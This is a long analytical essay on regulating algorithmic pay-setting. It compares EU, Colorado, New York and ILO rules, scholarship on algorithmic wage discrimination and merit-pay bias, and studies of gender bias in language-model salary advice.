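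About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, and many of them live in countries that are far behind in implementing the Platform Work Directive. Germany had published no draft law by late September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had just asked the government for one. Stawiska reports in EUobserver's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026) that unions also fear some governments will weaken existing labour law when they implement the directive, although it forbids using it to justify reducing protection.

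On deadline day the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). It can take late states to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them. Until a state writes the directive into national law, couriers there cannot usually sue a platform for breaking Article 11, because a directive does not by itself bind private companies. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive where they can, but they cannot invent a review procedure. So there is hardly any evidence yet of how often couriers will ask for a review or what they will get.

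### The AI Act, Colorado and the ILO

The directive covers only platforms, so a call-centre employee whose bonus depends on a sentiment score has no rights under it. The EU's AI Act may help, because its high-risk category includes AI systems that employers use to make decisions about the terms of employment, promotion or dismissal, or to monitor and evaluate performance. Pay is surely one of the terms of employment, though the Act does not name it. The developer must design such a system so that a person can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

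These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Even then, they will not amount to pay review, because an overseer who can override a bonus has no duty to reconsider it when the employee asks. Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but according to *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's labour-law blog, not every worker gets the full sequence of explanation, challenge and review. The GDPR provides for human intervention, but only after a solely automated decision. A simple raise table that an administrator fills in by hand would not count as AI.

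Colorado's law, SB 26-189, is less limited to particular technologies or kinds of employer. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, and it generally applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. It replaces a broader AI law that never took effect. The law firm Ogletree Deakins concludes that the new law covers employers who use software to "materially influence" a pay decision about a current or prospective employee.

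In the version of the bill before the Colorado General Assembly in early May, an adverse outcome included both a material reduction in compensation and compensation "materially less favorable" than others get. If the final act has the same wording, a worker on individualised pay could have a claim without ever taking a pay cut. However, CFO Dive reports that the law excludes "low-stakes or routine decisions" that do not materially influence pay. A platform would no doubt argue that 0.30 on one delivery is both low-stakes and routine, and that argument would be reasonable if each delivery were judged separately.

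Colorado's act gives an employer 30 days after an adverse outcome to describe the software's role in plain language, according to the General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The summary also lists rights to correct false personal data and to request "meaningful human review and reconsideration". But the employer has to provide this review only as far as it is commercially reasonable, according to the law firm Proskauer. Workers cannot sue under the act, which only the attorney general can enforce.

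Ogletree Deakins asks whether individual review would be commercially reasonable for an employer with hundreds or thousands of rejected applicants. A platform that sets 6 million prices a year could raise the same question. If volume were a reason not to review decisions, the employers that automate the most would have the strongest excuse. This is a problem for supporters of review, because they justify automatic pay by the volume of decisions but also promise human review to anyone who complains.

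Colorado's attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), which is about hiring, explains that under Rule 6.2, if an employer looks at a software-generated score or recommendation before or while deciding, the state presumes that it influenced the decision. If the rule works the same way for pay, a manager who sees a suggested raise of 4 per cent cannot take the decision outside the law just by clicking "Submit", and an employee who gets a poor raise could request a review.

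Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that several provisions of the October draft are operationally infeasible, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Failing that, the Chamber would accept staged dates, and it lists human review among the obligations with the highest impact. The attorney general had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw correctly replies that this promise does not bind anyone later. Workers might dislike the promise because it would give less attention to most pay errors, which are neither egregious nor intentional.

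The ILO adopted Convention 193, the first global treaty on platform work, on 12 June 2026. Delegates approved it 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The United States and New Zealand voted against it, and the United Kingdom abstained. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026) notes that the treaty applies to platform workers whatever their employment status. However, it binds only countries that ratify it.

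The convention requires platforms to pay workers on time and give them clear information about their pay and any deductions. Workers can request a written explanation of a significant automated decision that harms them. They can also request a review with "appropriate human involvement" in cases such as non-payment, suspension or deactivation. Our courier could say that the platform failed to pay 1.50 of her 5.20, but a courier who accepted a poor offer and was paid in full would struggle to claim non-payment. Governments have little guidance on what makes human involvement "appropriate", because the delegates ran out of time to finish a more detailed recommendation.

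### Prices that nobody contests

The courier at the closed bridge could check her pay against her contract and the distance she rode. Many couriers cannot make such a check. If the app offers one of them 3.80 for a delivery and would have offered a colleague 4.10, the first courier has no reason to complain, because she does not know about the 4.10. It is therefore risky to treat uncontested prices as correct, since a platform might receive very few complaints because its prices are impossible to understand.

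Couriers who do notice an error may ignore it. For someone who earns 12 an hour, the ten minutes spent on a complaint is worth 2, more than the 1.50 at stake.

Subasinghe, the legal director of the International Transport Workers' Federation, is more hopeful. He argues in *Making Gig Work Pay* that the ILO convention's information rules will discourage platforms from personalising pay, because workers will be able to recognise different pay for identical work. But a courier who learns that acceptance history affects her price still does not see anyone else's, so workers would have to compare their offers to spot the difference.

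The EU directive makes this comparison easier. Platforms must provide a private channel for workers to contact each other and their representatives, so two couriers can exchange screenshots of their offers. Workers also have a right to their data in a portable form. A union could collect the records of thousands of deliveries, look for couriers who earn less for similar trips, and request reviews on its members' behalf, including 500 claims for 1.50 each that no courier would have pursued alone. Platforms with more than 250 workers in a country must also pay, within reason, for an expert to help the workers' representatives examine a new system.

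Other information rights are less useful than they look. Representatives can ask for the average income of regular workers, for example, but that average would stay the same if the software moved 0.30 from one courier to another.

All this depends on someone organising the couriers, who often work alone and may not stay long. Representatives of self-employed people also have fewer rights, limited to the protection of personal data. The directive protects workers from adverse treatment after a complaint, but a courier whose offers fall by 5 per cent the following week will find it hard to tell whether the cause is retaliation or low demand.

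### When the formula is the problem

Suppose the courier does find out about the 4.10 and asks for a review of her 3.80. The reviewer finds that the software predicted she would accept 3.80, as its engineers designed it to do, so the platform sees no error. Under Article 11, the platform must correct a decision only if it infringes the worker's rights, and a low price does so only if it breaks a contract or another rule, such as a minimum wage or a ban on discrimination. Otherwise, the platform can send a precise and substantiated reply, on time, saying that it will not change the price.

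Supporters can answer that review under the directive can affect more than the single case. When a decision has infringed someone's rights, the platform must also take the steps needed to avoid such decisions in future, including, if appropriate, changing the system or no longer using it. The bridge complaint should therefore lead to a corrected map, which helps every courier who later rides that way. The evaluation required every two years creates a similar duty if it finds infringements or a high risk of discrimination, even if nobody has complained.

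This is an advantage over a complaints desk that only hands out refunds, but Article 11 does not expressly require the platform to look for other couriers who lost 1.50 at the bridge before it corrected the map. If 400 couriers lost that amount and only one complained, the platform might pay 1.50 and keep the 598.50 it probably owes the others under their contracts. The platform also carries out the evaluation itself. Workers' representatives take part, and the platform must consult them before it introduces or substantially changes a system, but they cannot veto the formula.

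A bolder reply is that review should not set the level of pay. Accountants' salaries, for example, depend on bargaining, the labour market and the law, not on one accountant's complaint to the payroll office. The directive changes the law by requiring courts to presume that a worker is an employee where the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Employees are generally entitled to the minimum wage where there is one, so this presumption may well help a badly paid courier more than the right to a review.

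The reply is fair, but it leaves most of the authority over pay with whoever designs the formula. Two couriers who are both employees and both earn more than the minimum wage could still be paid different amounts for the same delivery because one of them rarely turns down work. A reviewer couldn't correct the difference unless the law barred the platform from using that information.

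## The view that limits on data and purpose matter more than who signs

Some people want the law to specify what data pay-setting software may use and for what purpose. They care much less about whether a manager then approves the figure.

### Dubal's case against individualised pay

The idea owes much to the American law professor Veena Dubal's *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), which draws on several years of fieldwork among ride-hail drivers in California. Dubal uses "algorithmic wage discrimination" to mean individualised hourly pay that firms calculate with constantly changing formulas. The term also covers how firms allocate jobs, because a driver who waits forty minutes between trips earns less per hour than one who waits five.

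"Discrimination" here has its economic sense. A shop practises price discrimination when it charges each customer as much as that customer will probably pay. Dubal argues that platforms do the reverse with wages, perhaps paying each worker as little as the software predicts they will accept. Uber has called the suggestion that it profiles people this way "completely unfounded", and Dubal replies that outsiders cannot check. Drivers sitting side by side have recorded different base pay for the same ride, but their recordings don't show why.

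American equal-pay laws forbid employers to pay people differently because of characteristics such as sex, race, age or disability, but they do not forbid every pay difference between people doing the same job. Dubal accepts that individualised pay is generally legal if it complies with these laws and the minimum wage. The objection is that individualised pay violates the spirit of equal-pay laws. Workers have come to expect equal pay for equal work, and software that identifies people who will accept less defeats that expectation even when no protected group is disadvantaged.

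Dubal answers the objection that employers have always paid less to people who asked for less by pointing to unequal information. A candidate who negotiates a salary at least knows that a negotiation is taking place. In algorithmic wage-setting, the firm can calculate the exact wage that produces the behaviour it wants, while the worker can only guess how the firm arrived at the figure.

Unpredictable pay is a separate harm, and a worker can suffer it without earning less than anyone else. Drivers who depend most on the apps often described their pay to Dubal as gambling. *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages*, a 2025 Equitable Growth brief by Dubal and the political scientist Wilneida Negrón, describes Nicole, a health-care worker who drove for Lyft on Saturdays until she had made the $200 she needed for her mortgage. Within two months her daily earnings had fallen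 by as much as $50, and over the next year they fell by another $50, so she started driving on Sundays too. More drivers or fewer passengers could explain the drop as well as any profile of Nicole, but she couldn't find out the cause, and she still had the same mortgage payment to make. Dubal thinks large, well-financed firms should not make people carry this kind of risk as a condition of work.

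European drivers have used data protection law to demand explanations of their pay, but according to Equitable Growth, they found that the systems changed too often for the answers to help them predict their income. Dubal therefore proposes banning algorithmic wage discrimination rather than making firms explain it. Workers could not waive the ban; if they could, platforms would add a waiver to the terms that every driver accepts before the first trip. In Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions*, Dubal suggests that the ban could cover per-ride pay set by software, or personalised digital pay more broadly.

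### What a manager's approval leaves in place

In 2022 the White House published a non-binding guide to fair automation. It described delivery drivers who lost bonuses because cameras in their vans penalised them when other cars cut them off. The guide treated the mistaken penalties as the harm. Dubal identifies the company as Amazon and asks whether the harm lay instead in the payment system, under which small delivery firms depend on automated "bonuses" to cover repairs and wages. A reviewer could watch the video and restore the bonus, but the firms would still depend on the scores.

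The same reasoning applies to a manager who approves pay in advance, although Dubal writes mostly about work that has no such manager. Suppose a platform's software recommends 13.10 for one driver and 12.40 for another because the second tends to accept low offers, and a supervisor has time to approve both. If it is wrong to pay people less because they will put up with it, the supervisor's approval does not make it right. The supervisor could raise the 12.40 to 13.10, but only after learning the reason for the gap and rejecting it. To reject it, the supervisor would need a rule that willingness to accept less is not a good reason to pay less, and the platform's engineers could follow that rule without the supervisor.

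In 2019 IBM Japan introduced a "compensation advisor" based on its Watson AI, whose name suggests that it only advised. The company refused to tell a union what data the software used, and the union complained to Tokyo's labour relations commission that IBM Japan was using it against union members. Dubal reports the union's claim that its members' average performance rate for that summer's bonuses was 63.6 per cent, against 100 per cent for other employees. These figures do not show whether the software, the managers or something else caused the gap. If managers did approve each bonus, their approval did not help the union find the cause.

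For their brief, Dubal and Negrón examined 500 vendors of AI for managing workers and judged 20 at high risk of producing such pay, in workplaces including call centres and hospitals. Sixteen of the 20 connect their products directly to payroll or HR systems, often with little or no human review. The audit covers what the products can do and does not measure wages.

Equitable Growth recommends a ban on using real-time data to automate either pay structures or the calculation of wages. A narrower version would cover only the calculation. Both versions restrict automation, so an employer might claim to comply by having a manager click "Approve", a loophole that Colorado legislators closed.

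### How Colorado's bill works

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1210* (2026) would have banned individualised prices as well as individualised wages, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed it. Klamann writes in *Colorado Gov. Jared Polis vetoes 'surveillance pricing' bill prioritized by legislative Democrats* that the bill would have been the strongest regulation of its kind in the United States. A separate Colorado law, SB 26-189, gives workers explanations and a limited right to review.

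The bill's definition of "surveillance data" covers much more than footage from hidden cameras. It includes any data obtained by observing a worker or drawing inferences about them, if the data relate to personal characteristics, online behaviour or biometrics. Personal characteristics include ordinary personal data, even public information. A manager's performance rating probably qualifies, since it records observations of an identifiable person. The bill therefore relies on its exceptions to permit normal pay software.

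The bill treats software as a "price or wage setting algorithm" if it analyses surveillance data and is a "substantial factor" in a wage. Substantial here means anything "more than a de minimis or incidental factor" (*de minimis* means too small to matter). Most people would take the phrase to mean a main factor, which is a far higher bar. The bill also forbids using the software's "output" in determining a wage. A manager who sees a suggested raise of 3 per cent, thinks for twenty minutes and enters 3.5 has very likely used the output. Only a manager who disregarded the suggestion would clearly be outside the ban, and other people could not easily tell whether a manager had done so.

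The ban covers contractors as well as employees, but not public-sector workers. Wages include bonuses, commissions and any assignment of tasks that directly affects earnings, so a platform could not evade the ban by paying everyone the same rate and giving the best jobs to workers it favours.

An employer can still pay individualised wages if it demonstrates that they depend solely on data about the individual worker that relate directly to seniority or to the tasks the worker was hired for, including performance and new business. It must also demonstrate that, before hiring, it disclosed in plain language what data the software considers and how, for all workers whose pay the software helps to set.

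Suppose two sales representatives in Denver do the same job for 60,000 a year. The software recommends a raise of 5 per cent for one and 3 per cent for the other, a difference of 1,200, because the first brought in twice as many new customers. This difference is lawful, given that the firm told both of them before hiring them that new business would count and how.

Now suppose that both brought in the same number of customers. The software recommends 3 per cent for the second because a score from a data broker suggests that she is deep in debt and unlikely to risk changing jobs. The difference is again 1,200, but now it is unlawful, because her debts have nothing to do with seniority or sales. It would still be unlawful if the firm told her about the score or if a conscientious manager spent an hour on the decision. In the first case, however, the firm could let the software pay the raise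 without anyone's approval.

The two drivers are a harder case. The platform can connect the difference in pay to the task if one driver gets 13.10 because of a longer drive to the customer. But if the other gets 12.40 because they usually accept low offers, the platform might call that habit "performance", and a court would have to ask whether the platform hired the driver to accept trips or to drive them.

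The bill also requires employers to publish procedures for keeping the data accurate, explaining how the software used the data to set a particular wage, and letting workers correct or challenge the data. An employee whose record wrongly shows twelve days of absence instead of two could get it corrected. But the bill gives no right to have a person reconsider the raise itself, so an employee disappointed by a raise based on accurate data would get only an explanation.

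### The veto

The Senate passed the bill by 19 votes to 15 and the House agreed to the final version by 41 to 23, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting* (2026). Governor Polis vetoed it on 2 June 2026. Colorado Newsline's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis* (2026) quotes his main complaint, that the bill would "capture any technology that incidentally influences a price or wage amount". That is not quite accurate, because the bill expressly excludes incidental factors. But Polis was right that the bill was broad, since almost any factor that was more than incidental would count.

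Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor rejects bill to ban individualized pricing, wages* reports that Polis also pointed to SB 26-189 as a law that would bring more transparency when automated tools produce an unfair price or wage. Someone who shares Dubal's view would say that transparency doesn't address the problem, because SB 26-189 might give the sales representative with debts an explanation and a review, but it does not make her debts an improper reason for a smaller raise.

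Much of the public argument was about shopping. Polis objected that the bill would punish lower prices as well as higher ones, and found "little comfort" in its list of permitted discounts. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that had testified for the bill, replied in *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026) that the bill carefully exempted a long list of discounts. The bill does exempt familiar ones, such as loyalty programmes, student prices and refunds after a complaint, but this does not resolve Polis's worry about a harmless discount that nobody had thought to list.

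None of this shows whether the rules on wages were sound. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Richards (2026) warned in *Veto of HB 26-1210 from Governor Polis* that the bill could sweep in "beneficial pricing and compensation tools", but the letter's examples are discounts and loyalty rewards, which concern prices rather than wages. Richards also objected that the bill would allow private lawsuits, which could burden employers with the cost of technical disputes. That objection applies to wages as much as to prices.

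The Colorado Chamber of Commerce, the state's business lobby, was more specific. Its *Colorado passes bill outlawing wage setting based on AI surveillance* (2026) repeats the lobby's warning that the bill could cover scheduling systems, HR software and performance analytics. The bill would mostly allow performance analytics that the employer disclosed. Scheduling is a better example, because the bill treats task assignments that affect earnings as part of the wage. A program that kept parents off the night shift, and so cost them the night premium, might break the law even if the parents had asked for it, because childcare is unrelated to seniority or the job.

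The bill might also have outlawed the ordinary raise table. Such a table combines a rating, which is probably surveillance data, with a market midpoint, which is not data about the individual worker. Read literally, the word "solely" would then rule out the exception. The bill separately exempts "compensation reviews", but perhaps only those necessary to comply with discrimination and pay-equity laws. The legislators surely did not mean to outlaw raise tables, and the attorney general could have issued a rule to protect them, but an employer's lawyer would still have had good reason to worry.

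Common Dreams (2026) reports that Representative Javier Mabrey, a sponsor of the bill, has promised to bring it back next session. Polis leaves office in January 2027, so a new governor would decide whether to sign it.

### New York's narrower list

The New York State Senate's *S. 9132* (2026) deals only with pay. It would forbid employers to use an algorithm with personal or behavioural data to "set or recommend" wages, so the ban would cover advice as well as decisions. It would exempt algorithms whose inputs are limited to a short list, which differs from Colorado's.

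| Ground for pay | Colorado HB26-1210 | New York S9132 |
|---|---|---|
| Seniority | Permitted with disclosure | Not listed, but might count as a qualification |
| Job performance | Permitted with disclosure | Permitted, except customer reviews |
| Labour market conditions | Not in the exception for individualised wages | Permitted |
| Local cost of living | Not in the exception for individualised wages | Permitted |
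| Prediction that the worker will accept less | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Labor and Employment Law Insights (2026) notes that an earlier version of the Colorado bill allowed cost-of-living data, but the final one dropped it. New York's list would work better for an employer with an ordinary raise table, and Colorado's for a union with a seniority scale. Excluding customer reviews would help a driver who gets one star because of traffic.

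New York's bill also lets ride-hail companies use location data to calculate a fare from the distance and time between pickup and drop-off, but it does not mention the drive to the pickup. A platform that paid one driver 13.10 because of a longer drive to the pickup would have to argue that this distance is a job requirement. Otherwise it would have to stop paying for it, which drivers would not welcome.

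An employee could sue for $3,000 per violation or the actual loss, whichever was larger, and for triple damages if the violation was wilful. The employer would have to prove that only lawful factors caused a pay difference. This matters because the worker seldom knows what data the software used.

The bill has made little progress. It went to the Senate's labour committee on 5 February, the day it was introduced, according to BillTrack50 (2026), and in June LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S09132* (2026) still listed its status as introduced. The two-year legislative session ends this month, so the bill's supporters will almost certainly have to start again in January. New York's legislators did pass a bill against individualised retail prices in 2026, according to O'Donnell Solutions' *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* (2026).

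### Enforcement through payroll

An inspector has to know where to look to catch an employer that uses a debt score. Negrón's memo for the Federation of American Scientists concentrates on payroll and timekeeping systems, which Negrón calls the "regulatory choke point". An employer can use any software to score its staff, but the result must pass through payroll to change anyone's pay.

The memo would combine limits on data unrelated to the job with records that an inspector can use. Besides the decision trail, it proposes a map of which systems feed data into payroll and where workers' data go afterwards. It also proposes standard audits and a procedure for sorting complaints, so that an agency could look for the same fault across a whole workforce. Because agencies would rely on powers they already have under wage, civil rights, consumer and procurement law, much of this could begin before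 a state passes a ban. But an inspector who found the debt score would still need a law that made it improper.

A manager's approval could make enforcement harder. Suppose the scoring software runs outside payroll and shows its suggested raise on a separate screen, and the manager types 3 per cent into the payroll system. The payroll record will list the manager as the source of the raise. The debt score would go undetected unless the law required employers to record what the manager saw before entering the figure.

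### Which data should count

Colorado's disclosure duty suggests a rough test, under which data is a fair basis for pay if the employer would be willing to tell the worker about it. Workers may not like being told that they were paid less because they sold less, but an employer can defend that reason. Few employers would want to write that a worker was paid less because of debts. The test is imperfect because a platform could describe a record of accepting low offers as "engagement history" and hope nobody asks what that means.

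A list of permitted data also cannot fully control what an employer does with the data. Software could learn, for example, that employees with fifteen years' service rarely leave and recommend smaller raises for them, even though most people think of long service as a reason to pay more. Colorado's exception for seniority seems to allow this. Legislators could instead restrict the purpose by banning software that predicts the lowest pay a worker will accept, whatever data it uses. Inspectors would then need to know what the engineers had trained the model to predict, as well as what data it used.

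A ban on individualised pay would not make pay predictable either. A platform could offer every driver the same price for the same trip and still change that price every minute with demand. This would meet Dubal's objection about equal pay but not the one about gambling. To meet both, legislators would need something like the broader ban on pay that software sets for each ride, or a rule that platforms publish their rates and give notice before changing them.

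An employer could still use many useful incentives, such as commission, rewards for good work or a night-shift supplement for everybody. It could not offer an extra 20 only to the drivers whom the software expects to go home early. That would be a real loss on a wet night when the platform needs those drivers, because offering 20 to everyone costs more, and the platform might offer 10 or nothing instead.

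The most serious problem for this view is that limits on data and purpose can block raises meant to retain staff. Colorado's bill would have let a phone company offer a discount to a customer who asked to cancel, but it had no matching exception for an employee about to resign. IBM used software to find employees who might leave so that it could pay them more, which the bill would probably have made unlawful.

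When the budget is fixed, however, such raises leave less money for other employees. Suppose an employer has 4,200 to divide between two equally good employees who each earn 60,000. If the software directs 3,600 to the one who is likely to leave and 600 to the other, their raises are 6 per cent and 1 per cent. An equal split would give each 3.5 per cent. The employee predicted to stay may be devoted to the job, or may have a sick parent nearby and no other employer within reach. Supporters of a ban can reasonably say that an employer should not be able to exploit someone who stays for the second reason.

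The employer could still keep people by raising pay for a whole occupation that is hard to recruit, and a manager could still match a rival's offer without consulting any software. In its testimony for the Colorado bill, EPIC (2026) saw it as a merit that the ban left room for "human discretion in wage offerings". But the same discretion would let a manager notice the sick parent and offer 1 per cent, and neither state's bill would forbid it.

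## The view that less human discretion makes pay fairer

A manager can offer a 1 per cent raise to an employee with a sick parent only if the employer lets managers choose the amount. A binding formula calculates the raise from recorded facts, such as the employee's rating and where their salary falls in its range. A manager who wants a different figure has to get the formula changed for everybody, so final authority belongs to whoever writes the formula.

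Supporters of binding formulas argue that managers are inconsistent, so two people who do equally good work get different raises because they have different bosses. They also argue that managers favour some groups, often without meaning to. Letting managers override the formula would bring both problems back. If the formula gives two employees raises of 4 per cent each and their manager can lift one of them to 5, the extra percentage point can depend on things unrelated to their work, such as which of them complained more.

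Employers can set pay by formula without AI, or even a computer. Castilla (2008), in *Gender, Race, and Meritocracy in Organizational Careers*, notes that American employers used to give raises by seniority, or the same percentage to everyone, before merit pay gradually replaced these practices. The US federal government still pays most of its office staff on a seniority-based scale, with a step up after one, two or three years of acceptable work. Private firms have also deliberately limited discretion. In 2015 Reddit stopped negotiating salaries with job candidates because its interim chief executive, Ellen Pao, believed that men negotiate harder and that women are sometimes penalized for negotiating.

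Such rules leave some people worse off. A nurse on a seniority scale who spends five years at home with small children comes back several steps behind a colleague who started on the same day, although no manager decided to pay her less.

### Equal ratings, unequal raises

Castilla studied ServiCo, the article's name for a large American service company. A supervisor there rated each employee from 1 to 5, someone more senior used the rating to recommend a raise or bonus, and the human resources department had to approve it. Between 1996 and 2003, supervisors submitted 38,832 evaluations of 8,818 employees, and about a quarter of these evaluations led to a raise or bonus.

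Castilla found that women, ethnic minorities and employees born abroad got smaller raises than white men born in the United States, even with the same job, unit, supervisor and rating and similar education. Women and minorities did not get lower ratings than white men once Castilla accounted for their jobs and units. They generally did not start on lower salaries either, though new employees born abroad started 4.5 per cent lower. For women and minorities, the gap therefore arose mainly when a senior manager decided what raise to give for a rating.

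This is good evidence for a binding formula. If ServiCo had given everyone with the same rating the same percentage raise, the bias could not have entered at that step. Human resources had to approve every raise, but this did not prevent the bias. The department may well have checked each request carefully, but a request for 3 per cent looks reasonable until somebody compares it with hundreds of others. Employees could not easily make that comparison because they usually did not know what raises their colleagues received.

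Small differences in raises add up. Suppose two employees each earn 60,000, and one gets a 4 per cent raise every year while the other gets 3.5 per cent. After ten years, the first earns about 4,200 a year more.

The data do not completely rule out an innocent explanation. In 2003, 72 per cent of ratings were in the top two categories, so a 4 must have covered a wide range of work, and senior managers may have known which employees deserved more. But that would explain the gap only if white men born in the United States were consistently better than their ratings, and it is not obvious why they would be.

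Favouritism could also move to the ratings. Castilla notes that managers can manipulate ratings to justify the raises they want to give. Managers at ServiCo had little reason to do this, since somebody else set the raise. If a rating of 4 automatically brought a 3 per cent raise and a 5 brought 5 per cent, a supervisor could reward a favourite just by giving a higher rating.

### Bonuses for Patricia and Michael

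ServiCo's records could not show whether its emphasis on merit had caused the bias or merely failed to stop it. Castilla and Benard (2010), in *The Paradox of Meritocracy in Organizations*, tested this in three experiments with 445 people who had managerial experience.

In their first experiment, 229 participants, nearly all of them business students, divided $1,000 in bonuses among three fictional employees. Patricia Anderson and Michael Taylor both had a rating of 4 out of 5, and Robert Miller had a 3. The researchers swapped the written comments between Patricia and Michael so neither consistently had the better review. Before deciding, some participants read company values that based raises entirely on performance, while the others read values that left raises to the manager's discretion.

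In the first experiment, participants who had read about discretion gave the woman $51 more on average than the man. Those who had read about merit gave the man more, a result Castilla and Benard found in all three experiments. WAPPP Wire (2016), a blog of Harvard's Women and Public Policy Program, reports average bonuses under merit values of about $420 for men and $374 for women. It also reports nearly equal bonuses under discretion, which does not match the $51 difference, so the apparent advantage for women may not be reliable.

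These results are awkward for supporters of formulas, because the participants who heard most about discretion were not biased against women. But the merit values did not remove discretion, since participants who were told that the company was fair could still choose any amount. Castilla and Benard suggest that people who feel objective may be less careful about their own bias, although they did not test this explanation. If they are right, managers who see a software score and then choose the raise themselves might feel objective while still being free to favour whom they liked.

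There is less evidence here on inconsistency than on bias. Quartz describes a study in which Castilla and Aruna Ranganathan found that managers in the same company defined merit differently, often by the qualities that had led to their own promotions. A formula would hold them all to one definition, but whoever chose that definition might also favor the qualities that had led to their own promotion.

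### When managers had to answer for their raises

In the summer of 2004, Castilla showed the ServiCo results to nine of its leaders, including the chief executive. They decided to hold managers more accountable for pay decisions and to make those decisions more transparent inside the company. Castilla's *Accounting for the Gap* (2015) compares raises before and after the change.

The pay gap shrank in Castilla's study of almost 9,000 employees. The management scholar Griffith writes in *Diversity, Transparency, and Accountability* that it "went away", but Castilla, in his own summary, more cautiously calls the change a reduction.

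People still decided the raises, so this is evidence for better supervision, not for software. Supporters of formulas could reply that supervision worked by limiting managers' freedom, and that a formula would limit it further. They may be right, but the study did not test this. An accountable manager can also reward the employee who covered for a sick colleague and explain why, which a formula cannot do.

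The study compares one company before and after a change, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the result. The managers may also have behaved better because they knew a researcher had found a gap. Several measures began together, so it is hard to say which mattered.

Software could still help a company that copied ServiCo by checking managers' decisions without making any of its own. It can easily compare thousands of raises by sex, ethnicity, job and rating, which is tedious for people to do.

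### A gender gap without a manager

Even a formula that takes no account of sex can pay women less. *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy* (2021), by the economists Cook, Diamond, Hall, List and Oyer, examined the earnings of more than a million Uber drivers in the United States from 2015 to 2017. Hall worked for Uber. At the time, Uber paid drivers by distance and time and multiplied the rate when demand was high. The formula was the same for men and women, and no manager set anyone's fares, yet men earned about 7 per cent more per hour. Uber has since moved to dynamic pay, so the result describes an earlier system.

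About half of the gap came from speed. For example, suppose a platform pays 0.60 per kilometre and 0.15 per minute. A driver who averages 30 kilometres an hour with passengers in the car earns 18 for distance and 9 for time, or 27 an hour. A driver who averages 32 earns 28.20, which is 4.4 per cent more.

Experience also raised earnings, because drivers learn where and when to work, and men had more of it on average. The rest of the gap came from men driving more in areas that paid better, largely because of where drivers lived and to a lesser extent because of safety. Cook and colleagues could explain the whole gap by speed, experience and location, and found no sign that customers discriminated against women.

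Whether the gap was unfair depends on what caused it. Most people would accept that a driver who has learned the city earns more. They might be less willing to reward fast driving, or to pay a woman less because she avoids an area where she feels unsafe. A supervisor who approved every fare would not have noticed the gap or its causes, because each fare was correct.

The people who wrote the formula could have changed the gap without knowing any driver's sex. If the platform in the example paid 0.30 per kilometre and 0.30 per minute, the slower driver would still earn 27 an hour, but the faster one would earn 27.60 and the gap would halve. Choosing the rates is still a human judgement, and it affects every driver at once.

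### Asking a language model for a salary

The Uber formula at least treated identical trips the same way. A large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, has no pay table and generates a figure from whatever text it receives, so a name or a choice of words can change the figure.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (*Before a Human Reads the Name*, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek and Llama. They wrote male and female versions of 2,484 résumés for six ethnic groups, keeping work history, education and skills the same, and prompted the models to estimate a salary as a recruiter would. The average estimate was 0.98 to 2.82 per cent higher for the male versions, depending on the model and the prompt. The gap remained in all five models even when the prompt described a senior expert trained in fairness.

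Removing the names would not have solved the problem, because the male and female versions also contained different descriptions, such as "technical lead" for the man and "people manager" for the woman. Keita and colleagues used 300 of the résumés and four of the models to separate the effect of these descriptions from that of the name, title and pronouns. Descriptions typical of men raised the estimate in every test. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of the four models when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when it described the senior expert. Although an employer could reasonably say that technical leads earn more, software that never sees a name can still lead to different pay for a man and a woman doing the same work if people tend to describe them differently.

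A model can also favour women in one decision and men in another. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave 120 résumés to older models, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Llama 2, and varied the names and pronouns. The models were 14 per cent more likely to hire women overall, but most offered women less money. The overall pay gap was under 3 cents per dollar. Asking the models to be fair or to give their reasons did not reliably reduce the differences.

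Models can also affect pay through the advice they give candidates. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent 80,000 requests for negotiation advice to four models, changing the candidate's first name and pronouns but not the qualifications. All four recommended a higher salary target for men. The difference was $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models also gave more priority to remote work and parental leave for women, and to company shares for men.

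These figures are targets, not actual pay. But a woman who asks for $15,000 less may well get less, and even a fair formula for percentage raises would not close the resulting gap. Born and colleagues point out that an employer can compare what it offers men and women, while a candidate never sees the advice that a similar man received.

In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) asked four language models, 30 times per question, what salary a candidate in Denver should request for junior and senior jobs in five fields. The advice differed significantly in 111 of 400 comparisons between candidates of different sex, ethnicity or migrant status. The models gave a "Male Asian expatriate" significantly higher figures than a "Female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests. The researchers had built these two candidates from the characteristics that received the highest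 and lowest average salary advice, so the comparison shows an extreme rather than what most people would experience.

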